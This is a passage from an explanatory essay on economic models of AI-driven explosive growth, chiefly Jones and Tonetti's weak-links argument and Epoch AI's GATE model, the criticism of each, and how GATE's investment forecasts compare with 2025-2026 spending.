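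### Weak links

Recent work by growth economists suggests that σ may be that low. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use 0.3, while Erdil and Besiroglu relied on estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for substitution between capital and labor. Jones and Tonetti argue that such estimates are too high for substitution between tasks, because they also include firms switching tasks from workers to machines. They also point out that computers' share of US business income has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power has increased enormously. We would expect this if σ is low, because the economy would then spend a smaller share of its income on computing as computing becomes plentiful.

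Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold back output "weak links". In one calculation, machines become infinitely productive at all the cognitive work people do, which Jones and Tonetti value at a third of GDP. Output rises by only 18%, but this assumes the displaced workers stay idle. If everything used in that third of the economy moved to the rest, the gain would be nearly 80%. The difference is much larger when AI does more. With 95% of tasks automated and the same σ of 0.3, output rises 3.6-fold if the freed resources stay idle and 72-fold if they all move to the remaining tasks.

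Their main simulation does let people move and lets automation speed up research. When machines keep improving at the pace of the past 70 years, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. When machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and output becomes infinite shortly before 2060. If 3% of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls to 0.5% in both cases.

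Jones and Tonetti agree with Erdil and Besiroglu that growth explodes once machines can do every task. They disagree about how long that would take, and about what happens if AI can do most tasks but never all.

The slow timetable depends on uncertain measurements. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate what share of tasks machines did in each period since 1950. From its answers they calculated that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, but halving the estimated pace of automation reduces that figure to 0.1 points.

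Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that their model has no digital workers and no separate process of AI improving AI. The model also spreads innovation across all tasks, whereas companies would have strong reasons to work on the bottlenecks. Coey hasn't built a model with these features, but leaving out digital workers matters because Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument depends on them.

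### How the objections combine

Nine objections that are each unlikely to succeed can still make explosive growth improbable. If the five "unlikely" ones each have a 20% chance of blocking it, the four "very unlikely" ones each have a 5% chance, and all nine are independent, the chance that none does is

0.8^5 × 0.95^4 ≈ 27%

This is below the 33% to 66% range that Erdil and Besiroglu mean by "about as likely as not". They justify the higher figure by arguing that the objections tend to succeed or fail together. Huge numbers of capable AIs might find ways around several bottlenecks at once, or around none of them. A low σ would also strengthen every objection that leaves some work to people. This correlation raises the chance that nothing blocks growth. In the extreme case where the smaller risks occur only alongside the larger ones, that chance would be 80%.

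The objections can add up, so judging each one by whether it could block explosive growth alone misses their combined effect. Suppose regulation keeps 10% of tasks human, customers' preferences another 10%, and safety worries 5%. With σ at a third, regulation alone would still allow a 32-fold rise in output, but the three together would allow only an eightfold rise.

The final estimate is therefore a judgment. The authors warn against high confidence in either direction, though they consider anything below 20% unreasonably low. They are also inconsistent about what the estimate covers. In their conclusion, it assumes that AI capable of the work arrives this century, but in their introduction, they give about even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth both happen. Both versions appear in *Explosive Growth from AI*, Epoch AI's summary of the paper. The two probabilities can be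 nearly equal only if full automation this century is close to certain.

### Disputes over the premise

Some of the lowest growth forecasts come from economists who don't expect anything like full automation soon. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on them, and gets a rise in total factor productivity (output not explained by the amounts of labor and capital) of at most 0.66% over ten years. According to MIT Sloan, Acemoglu assumed that AI could profitably do only about 5% of tasks in that time. If AI cut the cost of those tasks by 13%, the gain would be about 0.65%. The formula is an approximation for small changes, so it can't predict what would happen if AI did everything.

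Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with different inputs, as the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains. They expect AI to add about 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth, roughly ten times Acemoglu's figure. In a July 2026 essay that Huxiu (2026) published in Chinese translation, Acemoglu still expected AI to be able to fully replace less than 5% of work over the next ten years.

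Other economists accept rapid progress in AI but doubt that explosive growth will soon follow. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think AI capabilities are already exploding, but consider 4% to 5% a more reasonable forecast than 10% for annual growth over the next 10 to 15 years. They make no prediction for 2080 or 2100, so they could be right about the next 15 years and Erdil and Besiroglu could be right about the century.

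Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, show how strongly growth depends on the pace of automation. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth.

Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, expects full automation much later than some other AI researchers do. Erdil's median date was 2040 in a November discussion with Kokotajlo (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI would set off runaway progress in AI research within three years without needing more chips, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Even if full automation came in 2040, explosive growth would have 60 years to begin before the end of the century.

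## GATE: what happens when investors see automation coming

Investors who expect AI to take over most paid work within ten years have a reason to build data centers now. Davidson's 2023 model represents this with a switch that raises spending once AI could do 6% of tasks. In GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), which Epoch released in March 2025, spending depends on all the automation still to come.

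The paper, *GATE* (2025), puts a single "social planner" in charge of the world economy. Each year the planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, AI chips, and research into better chips and algorithms. The planner also decides how much of the world's AI computation goes to training and how much to running AI. In the default version, the planner knows in advance how much effective compute each task will take to automate, and chooses the entire path to maximize

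∫ e^(−(β − n)t) · (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) dt

Here c is consumption per person, n is population growth, β is the rate at which the planner discounts the future (5% a year), and η sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With η at its default of 1.45, an extra dollar is worth about 28 times less to someone who consumes ten times as much. If automation will make everyone rich anyway, the planner has a reason to consume more today. It invests heavily only because the returns are large enough to outweigh that reason.

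### From money to computation

Research spending raises both the efficiency of chips and the efficiency of algorithms. For chips, with H as the FLOP per year that a dollar of hardware provides,

growth rate of H = θ · H^(−φ) · (research spending)^λ · m

where m is the remaining distance to a physical limit, measured in orders of magnitude, as a share of the distance at the start. Halfway there, progress is half as fast as it would otherwise be. By default, H starts at 10^18 and can't exceed 10^23. Algorithms follow the same equation with their own constants and a much closer limit.

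Before these limits matter, a lasting 1% rise in research spending improves chips by about 1.8% and algorithms by 0.44%. Davidson's figures were about 5% and 1.25%. GATE's are lower because Epoch measures research in dollars and assumes that 1% more spending adds only about 0.35% more research labor. Better algorithms get more out of every chip in use, whereas better hardware designs improve only new chips.

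Buying chips quickly is expensive. If x is the number of new chips in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, the default inputs multiply their normal price by

((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) / 8x

At x = 0.3 the multiple is 2.3, and at x = 1 it is ten. About 30% of the stock wears out each year, so the planner pays the 2.3 multiple just to keep the stock constant. Epoch took the 30% from the Titan supercomputer, whose processors lasted about 2.8 years on average. Heat ultimately limits computation to 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year, roughly what the best possible chips of today's kind could do with 1% of the energy that Earth radiates.

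### From computation to automated tasks

The automated share, a, stays at its starting value until AI's capability comes within the FLOP gap of C*. It then rises by the same amount with each order of magnitude. Suppose AI starts with 10% of tasks, C* is 10^36 and the gap is six orders of magnitude, so that automation begins to spread at 10^30. A capability of 10^33 is halfway across, so AI can do half of the remaining 90% as well:

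a = 10% + 90% × 3/6 = 55%

Each further order of magnitude adds 15 percentage points. Epoch's defaults are close to this example, with C* at 10^36.5 and a gap of just under six orders of magnitude.

An AI system's capability depends on the compute used to run it as well as the compute used to train it. By default, using 100 times more computation on a task makes up for ten times less training. This trade-off holds for up to 100,000 times more computation on a task, so a system trained with 10^30.5 FLOP could match the capability of one trained with 10^33. Running AI this way is expensive, so the planner does it only on tasks where the benefit justifies the cost.

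Some tasks also take far more computation than others to begin with. Replacing one person takes 10^15 FLOP a year on the easiest task, a figure Epoch based on software for reading printed characters. On the hardest task, it takes 10^24 FLOP a year, somewhat more than a common estimate for the human brain. The 10^28 FLOP a year that the model starts with could therefore do the work of ten trillion people on the easiest task, or 10,000 on the hardest.

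### From tasks to output

People and AI workers together supply W, the combined work on all tasks, and output is

Y = A · W^0.65 · K^0.35

where K is ordinary capital and A is total factor productivity. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is about 0.6. By default, people who lose a task to AI move at once to the remaining ones. An optional setting makes the opposite assumption, that they never work again.

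A calculation with these equations shows why growth can surge long before full automation. Suppose AI goes from 10% to 30% of tasks and does its own share so cheaply that only human work holds output back. With ordinary capital fixed, output rises by:

| | People move to other tasks | People never move |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.6 (GATE's default) | 51% | 29% |
| σ = 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | 26% | 7% |

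If the change takes two years, the first figure means growth of 23% a year and the last less than 4%.

Epoch holds A constant because if AI also sped up research in general, consumption would go to infinity for many choices of inputs, and the planner's problem would become very hard to solve. As a result, growth levels off after full automation. Once AI can do everything, doubling the chips and machines doubles output, but it doesn't make the next doubling any faster. Improvements in chips and algorithms can still speed up growth until they approach their limits.

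GATE leaves out improvements in ordinary machines, even though Jones and Tonetti find that past growth in US productivity came mainly from better machines.

### What the default run predicts

According to Epoch AI's *GATE* announcement (2025), automation raises growth to between 2 and 20 times the usual 3% a year. Investment in computation may exceed 10% of gross world product, about 50 times its level at the time. Even with modest returns to research, the world has enough effective compute within two decades to automate most tasks. In the default run, the planner immediately puts about 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI.

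Three months later, Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put the optimal level of investment for 2025 even higher, at $25 trillion. They reason that AI could eventually capture much of what the world pays for labor, so reaching that point sooner is worth an enormous sum. In their simulations, growth can pass 20% a year when AI does only 30% of tasks, though 30% growth requires AI to do roughly 50% to 70% of them.

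In GATE's default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. The starting inputs probably help explain why growth comes so early. They set the largest training run at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, while the world's AI chips can do 200 times as much in a year. A planner who used all those chips for one training run, and then used as much compute as possible to run the resulting AI, could bring AI almost to the point where automation starts to spread. In reality, the chips belong to many companies, which use them for other things.

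Users can change most of the inputs:

| Input | Default | Permitted range |
|---|---|---|
| C* (FLOP) | 10^36.5 | 10^33 to 10^41 |
| Starting automated share | 10% | 5% to 20% |
| σ between tasks | 0.61 | 0.17 to 0.83 |
| Yearly discount rate | 5% | 3% to 7% |
| Starting investment in chips | $200 billion a year | $50 billion to $800 billion |
| Starting spending on chip research | $100 billion a year | $10 billion to $1 trillion |

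The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin tried this for their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Both put the chance of 23% growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Benzell entered the most pessimistic values the website allowed and still got 10% growth in 2030. He argued that a useful planning tool should at least be able to produce a future without a takeoff.

### Doubt, spillovers and workers who can't move

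Epoch also thinks the default run is too aggressive. Potlogea and Ho call 23% growth in 2027 "extremely unlikely", and they describe three optional additions meant to make the model more realistic.

The first is the setting in which displaced workers never move. The second allows for research benefits that investors don't capture, because rivals can copy a better algorithm. It divides the apparent effect of research spending by a number the user chooses, 8 by default, so the planner does less research. Epoch's descriptions of this addition conflict. In the paper's appendix, the planner underestimates the benefit of research but the economy still gets all of it, while in the online documentation the benefit to society shrinks too.

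The third addition makes the planner unsure how far automation can go. In Potlogea and Ho's version, the planner starts out believing there is a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks. It can find out only by training a system large enough to test this, so investing trillions before then is risky.

These additions change the results less than one might expect. Allowing for uncaptured research benefits barely affects investment in 2025. Adding uncertainty cuts it from 24% of GWP to about 15%, still many times the actual amount. With all three additions, growth is 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, close to the fastest growth in East Asian economies in the 20th century. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

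Potlogea and Ho conclude that bottlenecks are weaker than they had thought. They are reluctant to keep adding bottlenecks, since at some point they would be forcing the model to give a particular answer. But every version of the model assumes that AI can eventually do everything. The planner can doubt this, but the doubt always turns out to be wrong, so users can see how fear of a plateau delays investment but not what happens if AI actually stalls at 30% of tasks. The result is also less robust early on than near full automation. In the calculation above, a σ of 0.3 combined with workers who can't move removes most of the surge.

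### One planner in place of competing firms

In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub praised GATE's treatment of technology and called the planner a reasonable place to start. In theory, competing firms in sufficiently complete markets would make the same choices as the planner, except about research. Golub thought that firms invest too little in research if others get the benefits, but may invest too much if the winner of a race gets a monopoly. They also ignore the harm dangerous AI could do to everyone else, so slower development might be better for society.

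Benzell and Fradkin raised the problem of duplication. If five leading companies each train a similar system, the largest run gets perhaps a fifth of the computation that a planner would give it. Benzell guessed that this might delay automation by only a year, because training runs grow so fast.

GATE's treatment of saving is a bigger problem because the model has one representative household. Real automation would move income from people who live on wages to people who own capital, and the two groups may save very different shares of it. Governments could also change the saving rate by borrowing, taxing or funding AI directly. A year before the podcast, Benzell advised Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu to let users set the rate.

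Golub's main worry was that σ never changes. An AI that makes experienced workers more productive today might replace them in a few years. Benzell objected to using one σ for every pair of tasks, since nobody knows how to measure how well trimming a hedge substitutes for driving a bus. Benzell recommended a low value to allow for weak links.

A comment under *On Not Feeling the AGI*, a blog post about GATE, similarly objects that the model has only one product, so it can't show people spending less of their income on whatever AI makes cheap and more on everything else. This seems only partly right, because with σ below 1, spending already shifts towards tasks AI can't do. But GATE does miss differences between industries, such as a factory that AI could run alone and a hospital that it couldn't.

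### Work without robots

GATE lets AI replace people at physical work without modeling the robots it would need. It treats ordinary capital as a single stock that serves people and AI equally well. Benzell and Fradkin pointed out that full automation would mean replacing much of that stock with robots and new kinds of factory, which could be slow. The switch from gasoline to electric cars, for example, is still incomplete.

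The omission matters more as computation gets cheaper. At the starting price, enough chips to replace one person on the hardest task cost about $1 million, so a $100,000 robot would add only a tenth to the cost. If chips and algorithms both reached their default limits, the same computation would cost a tenth of a cent, and the robot would account for almost the whole cost of a physical worker. Epoch acknowledges that AI will probably need such equipment and lists the omission as one reason the model's predictions are unrealistic.

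### The case that GATE is too slow

Some AI researchers think the model is too conservative. In *Comments from Ryan*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that its "fatal assumptions" amount to ignoring AI that is faster or better than people. The website's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than Greenblatt's median forecast. Greenblatt also thought very capable AI might greatly speed up the construction of chip factories, and noted that the model sets aside no computation for research experiments.

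Part of the disagreement comes from how GATE handles research. Progress in algorithms depends on how much money the planner spends, so better AI speeds it up only by making the world richer, not by getting more out of each dollar. Potlogea and Ho concede that this rules out a software intelligence explosion as people usually imagine it, in which AI improves itself very quickly while the economy hardly changes. Algorithms in GATE can improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the economy grows at absurd rates, such as 1,000%.

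### The forecasts against the record

GATE's growth forecast for 2027 is still untested in December 2026, but its investment forecast for 2025 has already proved wrong. The default run predicted that spending on AI chips and data centers that year would be over 100 times Epoch's estimate for 2024, which was about $200 billion.

AI investment in 2026 was still far below GATE's $25 trillion a year. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom's third-quarter shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes for Google, had as much computing power as 2 million Nvidia H100s, double the previous quarter's total. Even at $40,000 per H100, the price Epoch used for GATE, those shipments would be worth $80 billion. GATE's figure is more than $6 trillion a quarter, about 78 times as much. Broadcom is only one supplier, but the others can't plausibly make up the difference.

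Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons why investors don't behave like the planner, including fear of regulation or special taxes, uncertainty about the cost of robots, and reluctance to believe that things will change, but they say they can't identify the main one. Leaving aside AI's dangers, they still take the gap between investors' spending and the planner's as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. That evidence is weak, because investors would also spend far less than the planner if C* were much higher than Epoch assumes, or if AI could never do the last tasks.

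Investment fell short of GATE's prediction, which is evidence against its description of how investors behave but much weaker evidence about how automation would affect output. The 23% forecast depends on spending that never happened, so ordinary growth in 2027 wouldn't refute the link between automation and growth. Testing that link would require measuring both growth and the share of tasks AI can do.

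Epoch AI says in GATE's documentation that the model's predictions follow from its assumptions and aren't what Epoch expects, and that the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns. The results are still easy to mistake for Epoch's own forecasts. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) includes a 2025 Epoch estimate in a comparison of forecasts that range from 0.1% to 30% of extra growth a year. Potlogea and Ho's view is more moderate. They reject near-certainty in either direction, such as a probability below 1% or above 99% that growth of more than 30% a year will be possible by the end of the century.
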